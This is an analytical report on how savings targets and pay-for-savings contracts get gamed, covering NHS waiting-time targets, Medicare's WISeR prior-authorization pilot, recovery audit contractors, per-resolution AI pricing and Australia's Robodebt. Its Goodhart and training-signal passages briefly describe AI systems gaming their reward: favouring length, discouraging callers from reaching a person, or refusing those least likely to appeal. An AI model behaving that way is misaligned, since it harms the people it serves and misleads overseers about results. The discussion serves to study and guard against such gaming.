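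Trusts could also change what counted as category A. The category made up fewer than 10% of emergency calls at some trusts and more than 50% at others. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to fit the response time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded times inaccurately, and some had changed a call's urgency after the job was done. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire service had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

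### Whether the targets worked

Despite this, waiting times in England fell sharply. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that the number of patients waiting more than a year for a planned admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Three of 32 ambulance trusts met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it four years later.

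Waits might have fallen anyway, since the government was also putting much more money into the NHS. Comparing England with the other UK countries helps to test this. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target but no star ratings, and its rate of meeting the target stayed at about 50% between 2001 and 2004.

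*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) subtracted the change in long waits in Scotland from the change in England. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both countries equally. The English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland, although the comparison was sensitive to whether it used published or unpublished data. *Do Waiting time targets work?*, the University of Bristol's summary of the project, adds that shorter waits fell too, which counts against the suspicion that hospitals had merely moved patients from just over the limit to just under it.

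These comparisons assume that, without the targets, waits in England would have followed the same path as waits in Scotland. Only England had the full regime, so anything else that changed only in England at the same time would look like an effect of the targets. The regime also combined targets, public ratings and threats to managers' jobs, and the comparisons can't separate their effects. Bevan and Hamblin think the main cause was fear of public embarrassment but want more research on the job threats.

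After 2003, reported waits also fell sharply in two of the comparison countries, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Bevan and Hood suspect that England's naming and shaming put pressure on them. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* (2014), LSE's summary of Bevan's research, reports that Scotland later matched England by strengthening its own accountability against targets.

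Comparing countries can't show whether the reported figures are true, but other evidence helps. The inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic corrections to ambulance times added at most 6% to a trust's performance, while performance had improved by up to 20%. That estimate doesn't include reclassified calls or clocks that started late. In an independent survey of emergency department patients, 69% said they had spent less than four hours there in 2002/03, and 77% said so in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. The survey supports the claim that waits got shorter, but not the claim that almost everyone was seen in time.

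There is less evidence on unmeasured care. Between 2001–02 and 2003–04, the number of ambulance trusts that met the eight-minute target rose from 13 to 22, while the number that met the longer time limits for 95% of their less urgent calls fell from 18 to 11. Star ratings gave those calls much less weight.

The targets probably did shorten waits, though by less than the official figures suggested, and they probably harmed other patients to an extent that nobody measured. Bevan helped to develop the star ratings while working at the inspectorate, so his account of the gaming is hard to dismiss as hostility to targets. The LSE summary concludes that targets with sanctions can work if they measure something important that is hard to manipulate. It gives ambulance response times as an example, which is questionable because many trusts had altered theirs. By the same test, cash-releasing savings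 make a better target than freed staff time.

### Four situations that look the same

Bevan and Hood point out in their BMJ article that when a service reports meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened. Suppose a claims office has to save £1m with an AI system and reports saving £1.02m.

1. All is well. The office saved the money, and its decisions are at least as good as before.
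2. The office did what the target asked but let unmeasured work suffer. It saved the money by leaving claimants' letters unanswered, and nobody counts the letters.
3. The office hit the target and missed the point. It was meant to reduce calls by sorting out people's problems sooner, but it reduced them by taking its phone number off the website.
4. The office missed the target and hid the fact. It saved £700,000 and made up the rest by listing ten caseworkers under the training budget.

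Even a strict financial audit would expose only the caseworkers in the training budget. To find the unanswered letters, someone has to count work that has no target, and to learn what happened to the callers, someone has to ask them.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A good score can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for once people start to maximise the measure. The example deployments below are invented.

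The regressional form needs nothing more than random error. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the true goal. Choosing the highest *M* favours cases with a high *G*, but also cases with lucky noise. Suppose a department pilots an AI note-taking tool in 20 offices. The true savings vary around £100,000 with a standard deviation of £20,000, and the measurement errors have the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of an office's true saving is

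*E*[*G* | *M*] = 100,000 + ½ × (*M* − 100,000),

because half of the variation in the reported figures is error. The top office will report about £153,000 on average, while its true saving will be about £126,000. No honest measure with errors in it avoids this, so the department should discount the winner's figure before it expands the scheme.

Discounting works less well if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Savings figures can contain errors this large. If a few teams in a large programme confuse weekly and annual hours, most of the top entries in the league table will be mistakes.

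In the extremal form, a measure works in the range where people tested it but fails outside it. Say a council's AI system handles 30% of housing repair requests without staff, all of them simple, and saves money with no rise in complaints. The council then raises the share to 90%. The system now makes decisions about gas leaks and collapsing ceilings, which the trial did not cover. The council should test the system on such requests before relying on the projected saving.

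The causal form arises when someone changes the measure without changing what used to make it a good sign. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A reward model, a program that learns to score answers, may then learn to favour length itself, and training against its scores produces longer answers that are no better. A similar problem could arise with short calls on a tax helpline where an AI assistant answers the phone. Short calls go with good answers because clear questions are quick to settle. If a manager sets the assistant to end every call after four minutes, the cost per call falls but the answers don't improve. The manager could test this by imposing the limit on a random half of calls and checking whether those callers got what they needed.

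In the adversarial form, someone with different aims responds to the measure. If a council counts every chat that never reaches a member of staff as a saving, the chatbot's supplier can make the option to speak to a person hard to find. Most of the NHS gaming is of this kind. The AI system itself may also be the adversary, if training rewards it on a measure it can manipulate.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal forms require only selection, so a finance ministry that ranks AI systems by savings can encounter both without adjusting any system. The causal form requires someone to intervene, as a manager does when tuning a system.

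*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection has some force. Goodhart described a relationship that collapsed under pressure, whereas in the note-taking example a higher reported saving still indicates a higher true one. But someone deciding which pilot to expand needs to correct for both problems, whatever they are called.

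### Signs of gaming and the data that reveal them

Each of these signs is a reason to look at individual cases, but none proves that anyone has cheated. Detecting any of them requires data that a total saving doesn't contain. The AI examples are again invented.

- **Results bunch just inside a limit.** This shows up only in individual results, because averages hide it. Suppose a helpline claims an AI saving for every call that ends within ten minutes. If 540, 520 and 500 calls end in the seventh, eighth and ninth minutes, about 480 should end in the tenth and 460 in the eleventh. If the log shows 640 and 300, someone should listen to the calls that ended just before the limit. It also helps to look for spikes at other round numbers, which suggest careless recording, and to compare the pattern with the months before the limit existed.

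- **Cases change category.** The office needs a log that keeps the original category, along with the time of every change and the name of the person who made it. Changes made after the result is known deserve the most attention. So do large differences between similar offices, like those in the ambulance services' use of category A. An office could make its AI system look more accurate by recording its overturned decisions as "new evidence received". To check, someone who doesn't know how the office classified the cases can classify a sample again.

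- **Work moves to another budget.** The evidence will be in other organisations' records, such as the number of appeals a tribunal receives or the hours that council staff spend helping people with forms. If those rise in the month the AI system starts, and don't rise in areas without it, some of the saving is probably a transfer. Adding up the staff time spent on a case by everyone who handles it, from application to final decision, gives a figure that moving the work can't improve.

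- **Reported figures diverge from an independent sample.** Someone outside the team should choose the cases at random. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate a percentage to within about five points, so it would easily have exposed a gap like the one between 96% and 77% in emergency departments. Patients can misremember how long they waited, so a gap of that kind calls for a check of the records before anyone alleges fraud.

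- **The system counts a call as resolved because the caller gave up.** Suppose 7,000 of a chatbot's conversations in a month end without a member of staff, and the council counts each as a £5 saving, or £35,000 in total. Phone, email and front-desk records show that 2,000 of those people got in touch again about the same problem within two weeks. The council then rings a random 200 of the other 5,000, and 50 say they gave up. That implies about 1,250 people gave up and 3,750 got what they needed, so the saving is nearer £19,000, before counting what the people who gave up lost.

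## Paying suppliers out of the savings

Suppose the council pays the chatbot's supplier a fee for each conversation that ends without involving a member of staff. Contracts like this tie the supplier's income to the savings metric, so the supplier earns as much from a caller who gives up as from one who gets an answer.

Contracts that pay suppliers out of the savings can still be a good deal for the buyer. A council with no spare money can start at once, because it pays only out of what it saves. If the system saves nothing, the supplier bears the loss. A supplier that charges by the hour has less reason to look for savings.

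### Two theories of incentive contracts

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging pupils' curiosity, because the school day is limited. A bonus for the measured task therefore discourages work on the unmeasured one. Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best bonus can be zero if the unmeasured work is essential and people would do a reasonable job for a flat wage.

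The same problem arises if a company reviews benefit claims in return for a share of the money the office doesn't pay out. A reviewer could spend half an hour searching a file for grounds to refuse, or phoning the claimant for a missing payslip that would justify paying, but only the search can earn the company a fee. One of the paper's remedies is to give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The office could pay one company by results for flagging doubtful claims, and pay another a flat fee to decide them.

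In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny looked at contractors who keep whatever they don't spend. Their main example is a private prison, which can save money by hiring cheaper guards with less training. No contract can specify everything a good guard does, so the contractor can let quality fall without breaking the contract.

Suppose a contractor puts *e* dollars of effort into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) and lowers quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*). The contractor stops where *c*′(*e*) = 1, because beyond that point another dollar of effort saves less than a dollar. The public would want the contractor to stop earlier, where *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. This is the counted-share rule with a counted share of zero for lost quality.

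In the model, contracting out is sometimes better than keeping work in-house, because public employees gain little from cutting costs or improving a service and so do too little of both. Contractors do better where the buyer can specify quality, as with rubbish collection, or where unhappy customers can go elsewhere. Neither condition fits decisions about whether a patient needs a treatment well, because the quality of the judgment is hard to write into a contract and patients can't choose who reviews their treatment.

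### How WISeR's contractors earn their fees

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, is now testing this kind of contract. Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorization, where a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment. That changed on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The pilot covers 41 types of service, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The most common is the epidural steroid injection for back pain.

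In each state, one private company reviews the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, encourages these companies to use AI. Doctors can treat a patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS has a serious case for trying this. Its invitation to companies cited an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending, as reported by Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Unnecessary procedures can also hurt patients, for instance through infections. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims recover the cost of the reviews they do, and they and Medicare's other reviewers look by hand at fewer than 1% of claims, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits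 federal programmes for Congress.)

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how a company earns a fee when it refuses a request:

1. CMS sets a benchmark for the service. It takes the claims it approved in that state over the previous 12 months and averages what Medicare paid for the visit, including most other items billed for the same day but not the patient's own share.
2. It reduces the benchmark by a discount, which is the share of 2025 claims for that service in that state that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary. Medicare was already saving this money without the company's help.
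3. It multiplies the result by 25%.
4. It multiplies again according to the company's score on quality measures. A score of 85% or more earns the full fee, a score from 60% to 84% earns 95% of it, and anything lower earns 90%.

Suppose the benchmark for a service is $1,000 and Medicare refused 20% of claims for it in 2025. The discount lowers the benchmark to $800. A company with a good quality score receives a quarter of that, $200, for each refusal, and one with the worst possible score receives $180. If the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim.

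The company earns nothing for approving a request. The quality score can do little to offset this, because a company on the lowest multiplier can recover its losses by refusing 11% more requests. CMS also has stronger sanctions for poor performance, as it can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove the company from the pilot.

The formula also treats the whole benchmark as money Medicare would have spent. CMS acknowledges that nobody knows what a doctor would have billed. The formula also makes no deduction for treatment the patient receives instead. If a patient who can't have a $1,000 injection gets $600 of physiotherapy, Medicare saves $400 and still owes the company $200.

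The design does avoid one possible ratchet effect. CMS doesn't routinely update the discount, so a company that refuses more requests this year won't earn less per refusal next year.

### What the safeguards do

*WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes CMS's main protections. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, though this requirement doesn't show how many errors the reviews catch. Approvals don't need this review, so refusing a request costs the company more than approving it, which offsets part of the reward for refusing.

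A doctor who disagrees with a refusal can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company bears the cost of every resubmission but can earn only one fee for the same patient and service within 120 days. If it approves a resubmission in that time, it loses the fee. CMS also audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules.

The contract includes a clawback, which takes back the fee when a patient or doctor wins an appeal. But under CMS's rules, only a denied claim can be appealed, and a claim exists only after treatment. To appeal, a doctor must therefore treat the patient, send Medicare a bill that it will certainly refuse, and then contest the refusal. A patient who accepts the first refusal and goes without the injection has no claim to appeal, so the clawback is least likely to apply to the wrongful refusals that do the most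 harm.

Companies may also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents. If a busy clinic doesn't resubmit, the company can keep a fee for refusing treatment the patient needed.

From July 2026, companies had to exempt doctors from review if they had made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. A company may set a lower threshold but not a higher one. At 90%, one request in ten is refused, so at $200 a refusal the company earns an average of $20 on each request it reviews. If AI lets it review a request for less than that, each exemption reduces its profit. The company therefore has a reason to refuse a few more requests from doctors close to the threshold, and no financial reason to lower the threshold.

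### The early record

In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first study of WISeR's effects, by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota, Michael Barnett of Brown University and colleagues. The University of Minnesota summarises it in *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The researchers used a database of more than 300 million patient records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after.

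Relative to the other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15%, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use did not fall for services that CMS had planned to include but never did, so some other change in the six states is unlikely to have caused the drop.

The effect then weakened. The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, while the reduction in the other services shrank from 21% to 18%. The researchers suggest that the new process may have had early faults, that doctors may have learned to meet its requirements, or both. If learning explains most of the change, doctors are now doing more paperwork to give many of the same injections. Barnett, a physician, raised this possibility.

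The study doesn't show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it, which Neprash calls the key question. Medicare's savings from the 15% fall in injections would be the same whether the missing injections were useless or would have relieved people's pain. The fall also includes patients whose doctors never asked for approval, and the companies earn no fee for those.

Government letters and other records give a less favourable account of the pilot's first months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for documents about the pilot and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) summarises them as evidence of widespread delays and denials, operational chaos and reports of patient harm. The group is a critic of the programme, and complaints can't show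 how common a problem is.

Hanson describes CMS's letters to four of the six companies, which are in a later batch. In February, New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it had agreed to decide within three. CMS learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold the company's payments. CMS also wrote to Virtix Health, in Washington, about blank or unfinished decision letters, and questioned whether the company's pattern of refusals was consistent with the pilot's rules.

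Genzeon took responsibility and replied that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults, and told CMS that these had not affected its clinical reviews. The letters don't establish that anyone lost treatment they needed, and they show that CMS noticed problems within weeks and acted on them.

Delay can harm patients too, even when the company eventually approves the request. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who regularly drives two and a half hours to a clinic for injections in his spine. In February the clinic told him he needed approval first, so he had to make the trip twice. The fee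 formula doesn't include his ten hours on the road or the staff that hospitals hired to handle the paperwork.

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice launching the WISeR pilot was a rule that the government should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO rejected this, partly because the new reviews could change the outcome of claims and so affect the rights of doctors and patients. GAO has not ruled on whether the pilot is a good idea.

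Congress has twice come close to intervening. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or similar programmes in traditional Medicare, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. CMS postponed two of the pilot's planned services in April, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

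In early December 2026 the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December, so the next spending bill could end it. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services if the pilot continues.

### The recovery audit contractors

Medicare has paid contractors out of savings before. It ran a trial from 2005 to 2008, first in California, Florida and New York and later in other states. Recovery audit contractors reviewed claims that Medicare had already paid and earned a percentage of the overpayments they recovered. They also earned fees for finding underpayments, but underpayments made up only $37.8m of the $1.02bn in errors that the trial corrected, according to GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* (2010).

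In December 2006, Congress made the programme permanent and national before anyone knew how accurate the contractors were. Earlier that year, CMS had called the contractors a viable and useful tool and reported that they had identified $303.5m in improper payments. That figure left out the results of pending appeals. Appeals could take more than two years, so the savings figure was available long before the evidence about errors.

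During the trial, a contractor had to return its fee if the provider won at the first level of appeal, but could keep it if the provider won at any of the four higher levels. CMS chose this rule partly to encourage companies to take part. Hospitals and doctors complained that it led contractors to make questionable decisions. In the national programme, contractors had to return the fee if they lost at any level.

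CMS also stopped relying on appeals alone to find mistakes. Before a contractor could review claims widely for a new type of error, CMS had to approve the reasons and check a small sample. Another company was to re-examine 100 randomly chosen claims from each contractor every month. CMS planned to publish the resulting accuracy scores and consider them when it renewed contracts. GAO noted that these checks could reveal inaccurate decisions even if providers filed few appeals.

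CMS's 2010 update on the trial reported that providers had appealed 12.7% of overpayment decisions and won 64.4% of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 8% of all overpayment decisions. The health department's inspector general later found that, in the first years of the national programme, providers appealed 6% of overpayment decisions and won 44% of those appeals.

The overturn rate, the fraction of appealed decisions that are reversed, is hard to interpret. Providers probably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the contractors may have been right far more often than 64.4% suggests. But a hospital may let a wrong decision stand because contesting it would cost more than the claim is worth. The 87% of decisions that nobody appealed could therefore contain few mistakes or many.

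Handling the appeals also cost money, which the auditors' fees didn't reflect. Much of the work fell on the companies that process ordinary Medicare claims. One of them told GAO that the audits accounted for 99% of its hospital appeals in the 2008 financial year.

The programme also did little at first to stop the same mistakes from recurring. GAO found that CMS had taken no corrective action on 35 of the 58 most significant problems the auditors identified. The auditors earned more when hospitals repeated an error, even though preventing it would have saved Medicare the money without an auditor's fee. GAO blamed CMS for the failure because it had made nobody responsible for fixing the problems.

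The contractors' choice of work fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory. GAO's *Medicare* (2016) found that inpatient hospital claims represented about 30% of Medicare's improper payments but took up 78% of the auditors' reviews in 2013. Hospital stays are expensive, so finding a mistake in one earns the auditor a large fee. CMS had expected the auditors to review all types of claim. After it acted to limit the concentration, the inpatient share of reviews fell to 47% in 2014.

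The auditors did well by the usual measure of savings. They identified $14 of improper payments for every dollar CMS paid them, while another review contractor, whose costs CMS reimbursed, identified $7. Contractors that review more expensive claims have an advantage in this comparison, which doesn't measure how many of the decisions were right.

*Monitoring for Waste* (2024), by the economist Maggie Shi, provides the best evidence in the programme's favour. Some regional contractors audited more aggressively than others, so Shi compared hospitals on either side of the borders between regions. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the saving came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, rather than from money they paid back.

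To find out whether this harmed patients, Shi used a rule that made hospital stays much less likely to be audited if they lasted past two midnights. A patient who reaches the emergency department at 11.30pm passes the first midnight half an hour later, but one who arrives at 12.30am has to wait almost a full day, so the later patient's stay is more likely to be audited. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, and Shi found no evidence that this made their health worse. The audits seem mainly to have prevented low-value care, though hospitals spent money complying with them.

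This result is strong evidence that paying contractors from savings need not hurt patients, but it may not apply to WISeR. The auditors examined hospital stays that had already happened, and a doctor who worried about an audit could still admit the patient or treat them without a formal admission. Under WISeR, the company gives its answer before treatment, and a refusal may mean that the patient goes untreated.

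### Why clawback alone is weak

Clawback is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because a supplier loses its fee for a wrong decision only if somebody appeals and wins. Suppose a supplier wrongly refuses 1,000 patients and earns $200 for each refusal, or $200,000 in total. If 10% of the patients appeal and 80% of those win, 80 refusals are overturned and the supplier returns $16,000. It keeps $184,000, or 92% of the fees for its wrong decisions.

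In general, if a share *a* of wrongly refused patients appeal and a share *w* of those win, the supplier keeps

1 − *a* × *w*

of the fees. Fairer appeals make little difference when few people use them. If every appeal in the example succeeded, the supplier would still keep 90%. To remove the profit, the buyer would have to take back 1/(*a* × *w*) times the fee, which is 12.5 times, or $2,500 for each lost appeal. It could also make appealing easier. If half the patients appealed, the supplier would keep 60%.

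The supplier can influence how many people appeal, because a refusal letter that gives no clear reason is hard to contest, whether the supplier wrote it badly on purpose or by accident. This is a reason to treat such letters as more than an administrative fault.

WISeR's rule on resubmissions makes wrong refusals less profitable for the supplier than clawback alone would. Suppose doctors successfully resubmit 600 of the 1,000 requests, so the supplier loses those fees. If 10% of the other 400 patients appeal and 80% of those win, the supplier loses another 32 fees and keeps 368, worth $73,600. Suppose each refusal and each resubmission also costs the supplier $40 in clinician time, or $64,000 in total. The supplier then makes only $9,600 from 1,000 wrong refusals, less than $10 each.

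The deterrent is much weaker for expensive treatments, because the supplier's fee rises with the price of the treatment but the cost of reviewing a request may not. If the supplier earns $2,000 for refusing an implant, it makes a profit of $672 on each wrong refusal under the same assumptions. The recovery auditors' preference for hospital stays suggests that contractors notice such differences. The result depends heavily on how often doctors resubmit refused requests, which busy doctors may not do.

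An audit can do more if the buyer applies its results to all the supplier's fees. Suppose a supplier refuses 10,000 requests in a year and earns $2m. Independent clinicians re-examine a random 400 refusals and find that 60, or 15%, were wrong. The buyer then deducts 15% of the year's fees, or $300,000. Clawback at the appeal rates above would have recovered $24,000 for the same 1,500 wrong decisions. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, or $70,000, and the clinicians will sometimes disagree about borderline cases. But the estimate doesn't depend on patients knowing how to appeal.

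The deduction removes the profit from a wrong refusal but doesn't compensate the patient. To make the supplier account for the patient's loss, the buyer would have to charge it more than the fee, or pay nothing for savings until accuracy reaches a minimum standard.

### Paying for each resolution

Some suppliers of customer-service AI use a simpler version of these contracts, charging for each query the AI resolves rather than for each employee who uses the software. In 2023, Intercom began charging 99 cents per resolution for its AI agent, Fin. Under its terms, a conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left after the last answer without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, adopted pricing by resolution in 2024 and counted a conversation as resolved only after 72 hours without activity.

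These prices have an advantage over a licence fee because the buyer doesn't pay when the AI plainly fails and a person has to step in. The supplier also gains from improving the AI's answers. But a case still counts as resolved if the customer gives up or phones instead.

In the earlier example of the council's chatbot, 7,000 conversations a month ended without a member of staff, but only about 3,750 callers got what they needed. If the council paid £1 for each of the 7,000, it would pay £1.87 for each caller helped. A contract that cancelled the fee when the same person got in touch about the same problem within two weeks would remove 2,000 of the charges and reduce that to £1.33. The council would have to match its own phone, email and front-desk records to the chatbot's, because the supplier can't see the council's records.

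The supplier would still charge for about 1,250 people who gave up. Waiting longer before counting a conversation wouldn't exclude them, because they never come back. The council could estimate their number by ringing a sample of callers, as before, and reduce the bill in proportion.

A supplier paid by resolution also loses its fee when it passes a caller to a person, even if the caller needs one. If a housing officer takes over a conversation about an eviction notice, the supplier earns nothing, even though the AI may have handled most of it. Salesforce avoided this when it launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 a conversation, whatever the outcome, but a flat price gives the supplier less reason to solve the caller's problem. A council could pay £1 for a confirmed answer and 60p for a prompt transfer to a person. The supplier would then lose 40p on a transfer instead of £1, and would still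 earn more by answering the question properly.

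## Tuning a system to a savings target

The price of a transfer influences how often the supplier passes a caller to a person. The council can also change how often that happens directly in the chatbot's settings, without a new tender or business case. Most AI systems that handle cases or calls have several settings like this. Changing them after launch can raise the reported saving and can also affect how much people can check or correct.

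### The settings

Many systems attach a confidence score to every output. The office chooses a level above which a decision takes effect automatically, and a person looks at everything below it. Lowering the level means fewer reviews and a bigger saving. To see where the level should be, suppose the scores are accurate, so that the system gets a case with a score of *p* wrong with probability 1 − *p*. A review then prevents, on average,

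(1 − *p*) × *q* × *k*

of harm, where *q* is the catch rate and *k* is the full cost of a wrong decision. If a review costs £8, reviewers catch half of the errors and a mistake costs £360, review is worthwhile whenever *p* is below about 95.6%. If the savings metric counts only £60 of the £360, the break-even score falls to about 73%. An office that followed the metric would stop checking cases that the system has a one-in-four chance of getting wrong. Language models are often overconfident, and then even 95.6% is too low.

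The office can also reduce the review share without touching the confidence level, by having staff check only some of the doubtful cases.

A cut in the time allowed for each review is harder to notice. If a reviewer costs £32 an hour, a 15-minute review costs £8. Cutting it to six minutes saves £4.80 a case, or £120,000 on 25,000 cases, and the office can still report that people review a quarter of its decisions. But hurried reviewers are more likely to accept the machine's output, so they will probably catch fewer errors.

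Making it harder to reach a person saves money too. An office can take a phone number off its letters, add another menu to the helpline or lengthen the appeal form. It then handles fewer calls and appeals, but it also hears about fewer of its mistakes, so its error figures may improve while the service gets worse.

Some managers give staff a target for how often to agree with the system, because every override takes time. If 4% of the system's outputs are wrong and reviewers may change no more than 1% of all outputs, even a perfect reviewer can correct only a quarter of the mistakes.

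The last setting is the signal developers use to train a learning system. If a chatbot earns a point for each conversation it finishes without a staff member, training may produce answers that discourage people from asking for one. This can happen without anyone choosing it, and the change log may show only a routine update. If developers instead use appeals as the signal and count only overturned refusals as mistakes, training can produce a system that refuses the people least likely to appeal.

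### A cut in reviews

Suppose the office that runs System B, from the earlier comparison, cuts its reviews from 25,000 to 10,000 a year. Each review costs £8, so the office reports another £120,000 of savings. Each extra wrong decision costs £360, so the change loses money overall if it adds more than 333 wrong decisions a year. An extra 333 wrong decisions would raise the error rate only from 1.5% to 1.83%, which a check of a few hundred cases would probably miss.

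The result depends on which reviews the office drops. If reviewers had been choosing cases at random from a system that gets 4% wrong, the 15,000 cases no longer reviewed would contain 600 mistakes, of which reviewers would have caught 300. Missing those 300 would cause £108,000 of extra harm, so the cut would leave the public £12,000 better off.

If reviewers had started with the most doubtful cases, the cut would be much more expensive. On the error curve used earlier, wrong decisions would rise from about 1,470 to 2,680. The extra 1,210 would cost about £436,000, far more than the £120,000 saved. If the metric counted only £60 a mistake, the measured harm would be £73,000 and the cut would look like a success.

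Before dropping the 15,000 reviews, the office can estimate the effect from its own records by counting how many similar cases its reviewers correctly changed last year.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case of a government removing human checks to reach a savings figure. The scheme used simple income averaging, not machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how it happened. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) contains the commission's overview.

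Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year, staff checked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. They contacted each person and, if the figures still didn't match, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

In its May 2015 budget, the government promised that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7bn over five years. It expected most of the savings to come from pursuing 866,857 mismatches from three earlier tax years. This was far more than staff had been checking by hand, so the plan moved nearly all of the work online. The Royal Commission concluded that minimising human involvement was critical to the predicted savings.

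The department now asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

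Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and spent the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reported paying her A$13,000 for the year. The system would average this over 26 fortnights and treat her as having failed to declare A$500 for every fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, she would appear to owe A$2,600 (A$200 for each of 13 fortnights) plus a 10% penalty, even though she owed nothing.

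The reported saving could therefore go up when people didn't reply. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, averaging had been used to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Robodebt's savings metric counted a false debt as money saved if the person paid it, so the counted share for these mistakes was below zero. A system scores best on a metric like that with no review, however little review costs.

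#### The warnings

Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, the human services department's analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said the method of assessing income would not change.

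In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By January, newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, but ministers defended it.

Later warnings had little effect either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed her concerns to the head of the department. The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report that the department never accepted. In August 2018 a law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials neither finalised it nor acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. About four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews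 belonged to the phases that began after the early-2017 outcry, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

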